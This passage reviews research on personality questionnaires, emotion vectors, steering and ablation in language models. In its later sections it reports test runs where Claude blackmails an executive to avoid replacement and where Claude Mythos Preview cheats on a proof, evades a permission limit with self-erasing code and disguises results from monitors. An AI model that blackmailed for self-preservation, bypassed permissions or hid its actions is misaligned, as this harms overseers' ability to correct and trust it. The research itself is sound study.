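Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for directions in a model's activations that match the Big Five personality traits. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. They used the answers to score each character's traits and the explanations as the character's description. Then they gave the same model the descriptions, asked it ten general questions, and used regression to find a direction for each trait.

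Llama therefore supplied both the scores and the activations, which repeats the problem of circular labelling. If it wrongly scored a character as agreeable, the description would contain the same error, and the direction would be fitted to it. The scores fell within the range of 300,000 people's answers, but that doesn't show they were right for these characters. The characters came from the same online quiz that Geng and colleagues used, so human ratings were available to check the scores against.

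The quality of the regression fit isn't evidence for the directions either. With ten items per trait and five possible answers to each, a trait has at most 41 different scores. Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score. This left at most 41 points per trait, few enough for a linear probe to fit any labels.

Their better evidence comes from adjectives that were not in the questionnaire. The directions separated adjectives for the high end of each trait from those for the low end, most clearly in the middle and late layers. Directions for different traits were also nearly perpendicular, which is some evidence of discriminant validity. But the directions of greatest variance were nearly perpendicular to the trait directions, so these results don't show that the Big Five are the main axes of the model's activations.

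Adding the extraversion direction to the activations changed the model's answers when it had to choose five statements about itself from a list of ten, half of which came from the original questionnaire. The effect disappeared when the prompt also described an extraverted character. The researchers saw little change when they read the model's answers to open-ended questions, but they didn't measure those answers numerically, so they could have missed a small effect. The results link the direction to questionnaire answers, with little sign so far of a link to ordinary behaviour.

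### Whether the questions work the same way for a model

Measurement invariance is the requirement that items relate to a trait in the same way in two groups. People and models with the same level of the trait should be equally likely to give each answer. In the simplest version,

answer = intercept + loading × trait level + noise

and the intercept and loading should be the same for both groups. Suppose people's average answer to "I talk a lot" is 3 + 0.8 × extraversion on a five-point scale, with extraversion measured in standard deviations from the average. For a model playing different characters, it is 4 + 0.1 × extraversion. An answer of 4 then suggests a person well above average in extraversion, by 1.25 standard deviations, but a perfectly average character.

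Researchers test invariance in steps. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same traits in both people and models. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Comparing the two groups' average scores requires all three.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) first tested whether three models agree with statements regardless of their content. They reversed the scores of items such as "I am introverted", so that a consistent respondent would score about the same on these items as on the rest, and calculated the gap between the two. The average gap was close to zero among more than a million people, but about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4. GPT-4's gap was still larger than that of 89 percent of people.

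They then had the models answer a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 personas. In people, the items form five clear groups, but none of the models reproduced them. This problem did not show up in the reliability figures. Llama 2's average alpha was as high as 0.94, although the assumed structure fitted its answers very poorly.

A language model's poor fit should be compared with people's results, because people often miss the standard too. On an index of fit where 0.95 is acceptable, the five-trait model scored at best 0.58 for GPT-4, but only 0.71 for people who had answered a similar questionnaire. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues from such results that this kind of test is a poor measure of a language model's ability to simulate personality. People and language models differed more clearly when the analysis divided each trait into three parts and allowed for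 a general tendency to agree. People's answers then met or nearly met the standard, while the calculation found no solution for any of the language models.

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared questionnaire answers from 365 people with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. The people's answers to a six-trait questionnaire had a plausible factor structure with some irregularities. The answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced mostly arbitrary factors, including one made up almost entirely of reverse-scored items. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

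Average scores alone would have led to a different conclusion. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, which might have caused alarm. GPT-4's scores for honesty and humility correlated negatively with its scores for dark traits, as they do in people, and researchers might have mistaken this for evidence of validity. Peereboom and colleagues call traits inferred in this way "cognitive phantoms".

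But their design makes it hard to conclude that the models have no traits. Factor analysis relies on differences between respondents, and the 400 sets of answers came from one model whose word choices varied randomly. Asking one very extraverted person the same questions 400 times wouldn't reveal an extraversion factor, because their extraversion would hardly vary. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Sühr and colleagues' personas did vary, but mostly in details such as being a vegan or practising yoga, which may have little to do with personality.

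Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, avoided this problem by having newer models imitate real people from their earlier survey answers. In one experiment, Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five groups of items however much it was told about each person, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in only one condition. No model reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings in models and people. The loadings were often stronger in the models, which might mean that the imitations were more consistent than the people. Current models can thus recover much of the grouping, but a model's answer still doesn't carry the same information about a trait as a person's answer does.

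Differences between models may have yet another structure. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports the responses of 50 models to 45 human questionnaires, in which a single component accounted for 47 percent of the variance between models. Finding five factors among the personas of one model would not imply five factors among models, so researchers should state which differences they are studying.

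### Evidence that some scores are valid

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest case for questionnaires. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The team gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related qualities. They repeated every item under 1,250 prompts that combined 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats.

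| Model | Same trait on the two questionnaires | Average advantage over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Models trained to follow instructions did far better than base models, and larger models usually did better than smaller ones. The scores also correlated with scores on other tests as they do in people. In the larger Flan-PaLM models, for example, higher agreeableness went with lower aggression. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that some models give reliable and valid scores under particular prompts.

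But both questionnaires ask a model to rate statements about itself, so they are two versions of one method. They also share the 1,250 prompts. If an answer format made a model choose higher numbers on both questionnaires, it could raise the correlation between them.

A general tendency of this kind can't explain the advantage over different traits. Subtracting that advantage from the first column gives an average correlation between different traits of about 0.42 in GPT-4o and 0.56 in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Serapio-García and colleagues describe the Big Five as only weakly related in people, so the models' answers probably also reflect something general, such as a preference for desirable answers.

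The models may also recognise the questionnaires. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that models answered items about the same trait or value consistently on established questionnaires. The consistency disappeared when the researchers measured how likely the models were to generate particular responses. People's ratings of those responses did group by trait or value as expected, so the responses themselves did not cause the inconsistency.

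These results don't directly contradict those of Sühr and colleagues. Serapio-García and colleagues mainly compared total scores, while Sühr and colleagues tested how individual items group together. Total scores from two long questionnaires can agree even if models answer many items oddly, because the oddities partly average out. The two teams also used different questionnaires and mostly different models. Serapio-García and colleagues also have some evidence beyond questionnaires, since prompts that changed a model's trait scores also changed the social media posts it wrote. But this doesn't show that a model's scores without such prompts predict what it does.

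### Behaviour as a third method

Contreras tested that prediction by collecting 2,500 responses from the 25 models to ordinary requests. A group of 151 people rated a sample of the responses, and three AI judges rated all of them. People and the AI judges agreed moderately well about the models, at 0.51 on average. The correlation between the models' questionnaire scores and people's ratings was only 0.09.

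People's ratings of guardedness, a tendency to be cautious and refuse doubtful requests, were more reliable than their ratings of any other factor, yet their correlation with the questionnaire was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models the 95 percent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The questionnaire was about things that language models do, so the poor agreement probably doesn't come from using human trait words that don't fit the models.

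The choice of judge also mattered. For responsiveness, which covers being engaged and adapting to the user, the questionnaire correlated with the AI judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's at 0.18. Contreras treats this gap as suggestive because the study included few models. If the gap is real, language models may share a concept of responsiveness that differs from people's, and researchers using only AI judges would have mistaken the 0.53 correlation for evidence of convergent validity. The same risk applies to trait vectors when one language model writes the scenarios and another decides which responses express the trait.

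For vectors like those of Geng and colleagues, the next step would be to fill in the full multitrait-multimethod table. A researcher could write a few hundred personas without using trait ratings, then measure the warmth and competence of each using activations, a questionnaire and people's ratings of what the model writes. The activations should come from different conversations than the rated text, or both measures could depend on the same words. If the warmth direction predicted people's warmth ratings in new conversations, and predicted them better than their competence ratings, it would pass a test that a match between two similarity tables can't provide.

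## Testing whether the model uses the structure

A warmth direction in a model's activations could predict how people will rate the model's writing without helping to produce it, because activations contain information that later layers don't use. The two main ways to test whether a network uses a direction are steering and ablation.

### Adding a direction and removing one

Steering adds a direction to the activations. If h is the activation at one token, v is the direction, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths, then

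h′ = h + c ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The strength c sets the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's own length. Some studies use the average length of many activations instead.

Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along one or more directions:

h′ = h − β Σₖ (h · uₖ) uₖ

Each uₖ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Together they span a subspace whose rank is the number of directions. The fraction β runs from 0, which removes nothing, to 1, which removes everything in the subspace. For example, the activation (6, 8) has length 10. Steering it along (1, 0) at strength 0.1 gives (7, 8), and fully ablating that direction gives (0, 8).

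Steering can show that the network responds to a direction without showing that it relies on that direction for ordinary text, especially if steering takes activations beyond their normal range. Ablation tests whether the network needs the direction, but it can also disrupt the network's processing. If activations on almost every text have a large component along the direction, setting that component to zero gives later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

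Any large enough change will disturb a network, so steering and ablation both need a comparison. Researchers compare steering with random directions scaled to the same length, and ablation with random subspaces of the same rank. The ablation comparison should also match the amount removed, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and directions extracted from activations tend to be among those with high variance. Removing seven of these can change an activation far more than removing seven random ones.

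### Steering Claude

To test whether emotion vectors affect preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between 64 activities, two at a time. The activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. An activity's score tended to rise with how strongly it activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and fall with how strongly it activated the "hostile" vector (r = −0.74).

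The researchers then steered half of the activities with each of 35 emotion vectors, at a strength of 0.5, and left the other half unsteered for comparison. Steering with "blissful" raised the activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, it would now choose the steered one about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector's natural activation had predicted preference.

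All the vectors had the same strength, so a general disturbance can't explain why some raised preferences and others lowered them in the predicted order. But a single direction for "good option" could produce the same result without 35 separate emotional influences, because each emotion vector would shift preferences in proportion to its overlap with that direction.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg and colleagues (2026) report evidence for such a direction in Gemma-3-27B. Their probe found a direction that tracks which tasks the model prefers. Adding it to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of another controlled the model's choice, even when only one of the tasks was harmful. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

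Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude in a test where it plays a company's AI system and learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to replace it. In one version of the test, Claude blackmailed the executive 22 percent of the time without steering. At steering strengths of at most 0.1, adding the "desperate" vector or subtracting the "calm" one made blackmail more common, and the opposite changes made it rarer. With the strongest subtraction of "calm", however, Claude often emailed the whole company about the affair. This did not count as blackmail, so the blackmail rate alone would make the behaviour look like an improvement.

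Steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that valence alone does not drive it. Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that they steered only with individual emotions and never along the first component, so the experiments don't test whether Claude uses the order from unpleasant to pleasant.

Sun and colleagues came closer to testing the arrangement by steering Llama 3.1 along their fitted valence and arousal axes. The model answered neutral prompts, and a separate program rated its answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the changes in ratings at the greatest steering strength.

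| Steering towards | Change in rated valence | Change in rated arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Activated | Negligible | +0.50 |
| Calm | Negligible | −0.16 |

Steering along the valence axis changed valence as expected. The arousal results are harder to interpret, because steering towards "pleasant" raised arousal almost as much as steering towards "activated". Sun and colleagues explain that people rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language. The best sign that the axes are separate is that steering along the arousal axis barely changed valence.

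### Matching the size of an ablation

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, show how much an ablation result can depend on what it is compared with. They extracted vectors for eight emotions from two small Qwen models, removed the subspace these vectors span, and measured how well the models still classified tweets as positive or negative. The eight vectors add up to zero, so the subspace has rank seven. The table gives the size of each change as its squared length, as a percentage of the activation's squared length.

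| Measure | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before removal | 87.17% | 87.50% |
| Loss from removing the emotion subspace | 9.33 points | 9.67 points |
| Loss from removing a random subspace of rank seven | 0.78 points | 0.46 points |
| Size of the change, emotion subspace | 4.66% | 8.10% |
| Size of the change, random subspace | 0.77% | 0.35% |
| Extra loss from the emotion subspace at equal size | 2.39 points | 1.10 points |

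When only rank is matched, removing the emotion subspace seems to do 12 times as much damage as random removal in the smaller model and 21 times as much in the larger one. But it also changes the activations about 6 and 23 times as much. Khan and colleagues therefore reduced β for each tweet until both removals changed the activations equally. The remaining gaps in damage are much smaller, at 2.39 and 1.10 points. Because the size of the change grows with the square of β, matching it meant removing only about 41 percent of the emotion component in the smaller model and 21 percent in the larger. The fair comparison therefore measures the effect of weakening the component rather than fully removing it.

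The study used 600 tweets and 50 random subspaces. Both extra losses remained significant after a Holm correction, which adjusts for the number of tests, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.042. A stricter set of intervals excluded zero only for the smaller model. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after the correction. Khan and colleagues treat all these results as exploratory, partly because they had already looked at results for these tweets.

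Even the effect on tweets may have little to do with emotion specifically. The emotion subspace contained 57 to 59 percent of the direction that separates positive from negative tweets, compared with about 1 percent or less for a random subspace. Removing any subspace with that much overlap should make sentiment harder to classify. Khan and colleagues therefore conclude that they have not found a uniquely emotional mechanism. A closer control would be a subspace that overlaps equally with sentiment but is derived from something else, such as product ratings.

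Their steering results show why one random direction isn't enough as a control. In the larger model, they added and subtracted a direction running from unpleasant to pleasant emotions at a strength of 0.05. This changed the model's preference for the answer "positive" over "negative" by 0.276 in log-probability. The median for 50 random directions was 0.136, so the emotion direction would probably have had a larger effect than a single random one. But the strongest random direction reached 0.590. After they removed the directions found in neutral text, the emotion direction's effect rose to 1.214, about twice the strongest random result.

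### Does steering change the emotion or the words?

Emotion vectors can change behaviour just by making certain words more likely. In Claude, the "desperate" vector directly raises the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raises those of "tears" and "lonely". Sun and colleagues call this kind of effect lexical mediation and use it to explain why steering towards high arousal made Llama refuse fewer harmful requests.

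About 77 percent of Llama's refusals contained "I can't", while none of its compliant answers did. Typical refusal words lie towards the unpleasant, calm part of the valence–arousal plane, and words such as "Here" and "Yes" lie towards the pleasant part. Steering therefore changes which words are likely to begin the answer, and the model continues from there. At an arousal steering strength of 0.30, the share of requests for which the most likely first word was a refusal word fell from 91 to 68 percent, and the refusal rate fell from 86.5 to 59.5 percent.

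Steering along random directions changed the refusal rate by only 2 to 3 points. Some of these directions apparently lay in the valence–arousal plane, where every direction combines the two axes, so it is odd that they had no more effect than the others. At a very high steering strength of 0.45, refusals of harmful requests fell to 5 percent, but 29 to 71 percent of outputs under arousal steering were no longer normal responses, depending on the direction.

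To test their account, Sun and colleagues chose 21 words or word pieces typical of refusing or complying. They recorded each one's score at the start of the answer and held it at that value for the rest. The table gives the resulting refusal rates.

| Steering | Scores free | 21 typical words held | 21 random words held |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 26.0% | 86.5% |
| Towards low arousal | 90.0% | 44.0% | 90.0% |

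They conclude that both refusal and the effect of steering depend on these words. The conclusion about refusal has some support, but the figures don't support the one about steering. Steering raised refusals by 3.5 points when the typical words' scores could change and by 18 points when those scores were held fixed. If steering worked only by changing those scores as the model wrote its answer, holding them fixed should have removed its effect.

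The result doesn't refute the lexical account either. The recorded scores may already have included the effect of steering on the first word, and a refusal rate of 86.5 percent leaves little room for an increase. The random words are also a poor comparison. "I" is a very likely first word, so holding its score at the starting value could disrupt every later sentence, whereas most random words are unlikely throughout the answer. A fairer control would use words that are as common as "I" at the start of an answer but unrelated to refusing.

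Under the lexical account, steering should stop working if the model can refuse without using any of these words. A researcher could have the model refuse by pressing a button or choosing between two arbitrary symbols. They could also remove the part of the steering direction that directly makes the refusal words more likely. If steering changes how the model evaluates the request, it should still work after both changes.

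Some results suggest that word choice isn't the whole explanation. The test of Claude's preferences compared only the scores of the letters A and B, so a higher probability of emotional words can't directly explain the shifts in preference. On multiple-choice questions, steering Llama towards low arousal also reduced its agreement with users' political opinions from 78 to 61 percent. Sun and colleagues don't claim that lexical mediation is the only mechanism.

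### Emotions or the situations that cause them?

Even if steering along a direction affects a model's decisions, the direction may represent something other than an emotion. A character who has run out of options is usually desperate, so a vector built from stories about desperation might represent having few options left. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the extraction method can't separate the two. It finds any direction that correlates with the emotion in the stories, including features of a situation such as how constrained someone is or whether anyone is watching. Steering along that direction will then change the model's representation of the situation as well as any emotion.

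Peiris compares the two readings using results that Anthropic published in April 2026 about a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. When Mythos was stuck on a task, activation along the "desperate" vector rose. It fell once the model found a way forward, even by cheating. In one case, Mythos was attempting an impossible proof, and its "desperate" activation fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong answer anomalous if the vectors track emotions. That argument is weak because people also feel satisfied with proofs they wrongly believe.

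Another of Anthropic's results better supports the situational reading. Vectors for pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, while vectors for unpleasant ones, such as "paranoid", made them less common. A vector for "perfectionist", which is a trait rather than an emotion, also made them less common. Perhaps the "paranoid" and "perfectionist" vectors have the same effect because both put the model in a situation that calls for care.

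The readings make different predictions about episodes in which Mythos hid what it was doing. In one, it got around a permission limit with code that erased itself. In another, it widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic analysed these episodes with sparse autoencoders and found active features for concealment and strategic manipulation, but did not report the emotion vectors for them.

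Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors on the same episodes. If they stay flat while the concealment features are active, the structure that matters for this behaviour lies outside the emotion vectors. If they show a recognisable pattern that follows the concealment features, the emotional reading holds. The permission episode allows a sharper comparison, because Peiris expects emotional activity to continue through both the workaround and the cover-up if the emotional reading is right, but to stop at the cover-up if the situational reading is right.

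Peiris did not run this test, so the paper's evidence is a new interpretation of published results. The test would also be more decisive about monitoring than about what the vectors mean. If the emotion vectors stayed flat during concealment, that would show that a monitor relying on them could miss it. But people can conceal things calmly, so the "desperate" vector might still track desperation in other situations. If the vectors did respond, a defender of the situational reading could say that concealment merely correlates with certain emotions.

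A more direct test would separate the emotion from its usual cause. Researchers could give the model stories about two people who receive the same eviction notice, one desperate and one calm, and a third person who is desperate over a missing sock. A vector for desperation should be active for the two desperate people, while a vector for having few options should be active for the two facing eviction.

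### A direction learned from reward

Cronbach and Meehl recommended checking a measure against other things it should relate to. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) do this for valence in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They trained language models to move through a maze described in text. The squares contained emoji chosen to have no emotional associations, and one emoji earned a reward while another earned a penalty.

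After training, the researchers took the average activation for routes that ended on the rewarded emoji and subtracted the average for the other routes. They did the same for the penalised emoji. The two directions were nearly opposite. Williams describes how, in the small model Qwen3-4B, the reward direction lay on the pleasant side of the main component of a set of emotion vectors, and the penalty direction lay on the unpleasant side. Directions extracted in the same way from the model before maze training did not have this pattern.

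The maze contained no tears, parties or clenched fists, so the vocabulary of the emotion stories can't explain why a direction learned from maze rewards lines up with valence. However, the cosine similarity between the valence component and the axis from penalty to reward was only 0.12, so valence accounts for about 1.4 percent of that axis's squared length. Random directions would usually be even less similar, but activations vary more in some directions than in others, so comparison with the model before training is a better control than comparison with random directions.

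Han and colleagues also found that adding the penalty direction made models refuse more, express less confidence in their answers and get stuck correcting themselves. These effects appeared even in models that had never trained on the maze, so Han and colleagues argue that training used an existing axis for "how well or badly the system is doing, relative to its goals". Most of the results remained when supervised training replaced reinforcement learning, so reward may not be essential.

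The relation was worth testing because it could have failed, but Peiris's situational reading also predicts it. People describe success in pleasant words and failure in unpleasant ones, so a direction for success would probably align with valence even if it had nothing to do with pleasure. Williams gives the example of a chess player who tracks how a game is going without feeling much about it. The alignment is good evidence that the valence component relates to something beyond the words of the stories, but weaker evidence that it relates to emotion.

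### When causal tests mislead

Tests that change a network's activations can still find structure in a random network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers train a map from the network's activations to the steps of the algorithm. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the part of the activations that supposedly represents one step from the first run into the second, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

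Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. They also reached 100 percent accuracy on this test with language models whose weights were random, even though those models couldn't do the task, which was to identify who receives something in a sentence. The accuracy came from the map, just as a flexible probe's accuracy can come from the probe itself.

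Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this general result, but it may miss information that a network represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. Steering with a difference of means is less vulnerable to this problem because nobody trains a map to produce the desired effect. A study that trains a map to find an "emotion" intervention should repeat the training on random networks.

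Intervention tests can miss a structure that the model uses, or make an unused one look used. Gilg and colleagues could control Gemma's choices by steering along a direction, but Williams reports that removing the same direction left the model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged. Another part of the network may have taken over, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the "hydra effect". Or the direction may be able to change a choice when steered but normally have little influence on it. Replacing part of an activation can also create false evidence of use by opening a pathway that the network wasn't using.

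To distinguish these explanations, researchers could remove every direction from which a probe can still read the preference, across several layers at once, and check whether later parts of the network become more active to compensate. They could also replace the activation with one from another real text instead of adding an arbitrary amount, which is less likely to activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Gilg and colleagues found no steering effect in a larger Qwen model, so any explanation for Gemma may not apply to other models.

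### Using the concept of fear and being afraid

Even if a direction passes all these tests, the model may use it only to work out what a frightened person would say. Claude uses the same emotion vectors for itself, the user and fictional characters. Williams argues that this fits the model having beliefs about someone's emotions at least as well as it fits the model having emotions of its own, since a person feels only their own fear but can also think about a friend's.

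Williams sets consciousness aside and asks whether models have states that function like pleasant and unpleasant feelings. The directions found so far meet some basic requirements: they have positive and negative ends, vary in strength, and respond to suitable events without the model being asked how it feels. But preferences, judgements of value and role-play could meet these requirements too. Feelings also make people try to prolong or end an experience, and they bias attention, memory and judgement. A person in a bad mood, for example, is more likely to read an ambiguous remark as hostile. Williams finds that the main studies either haven't tested models for these effects or have only weak evidence of them.

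Others think the evidence is already stronger. Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that models "behave robustly as though they have wellbeing", while accepting that they may not be conscious. The researchers showed models pairs of conversations, presented as the models' own, and asked which had made them happier. The choices were fairly consistent, and more so in larger models. Models that could end a conversation tended to do so more often in the kinds they had ranked low.

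Ending a conversation is more like what an unpleasant feeling would cause than writing sad text is. But Williams notes that the relation between calling a conversation sad and ending it was much stronger in some models than in others, and that judging a request inappropriate could lead a model to do both. Asking a model which conversation made it happier also assumes that it can be happy, so the question may invite role-play. Steering along the direction found by Ren and colleagues' probe could have shown whether that direction causes models to leave, but they did not do this.

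Shared vectors don't rule out emotional states, because people probably also use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's. Some philosophers argue that any mental states would belong to the character a model plays, not to the network. On that view, it isn't surprising that one vector serves many characters. Williams leans towards the view that the model is role-playing, partly because the character seems to depend on an explicit representation inside the model, much as an actor keeps a part in mind.

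Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions" and say the term is useful for predicting behaviour whether or not the model has emotions as people do. The term is reasonable for predicting blackmail, but it leaves open whether the model is in an emotional state.

One missing test would check whether a model does something like taking a painkiller. The model would learn that one option reduces its activation along a direction associated with unpleasantness but leaves the conversation unchanged. If it chose that option more often when the activation was high, and did not choose a similar option tied to a random direction, role-play would be a less plausible explanation. The result would still leave open whether the state feels like anything, because it would only show how the state affects the model's choices.
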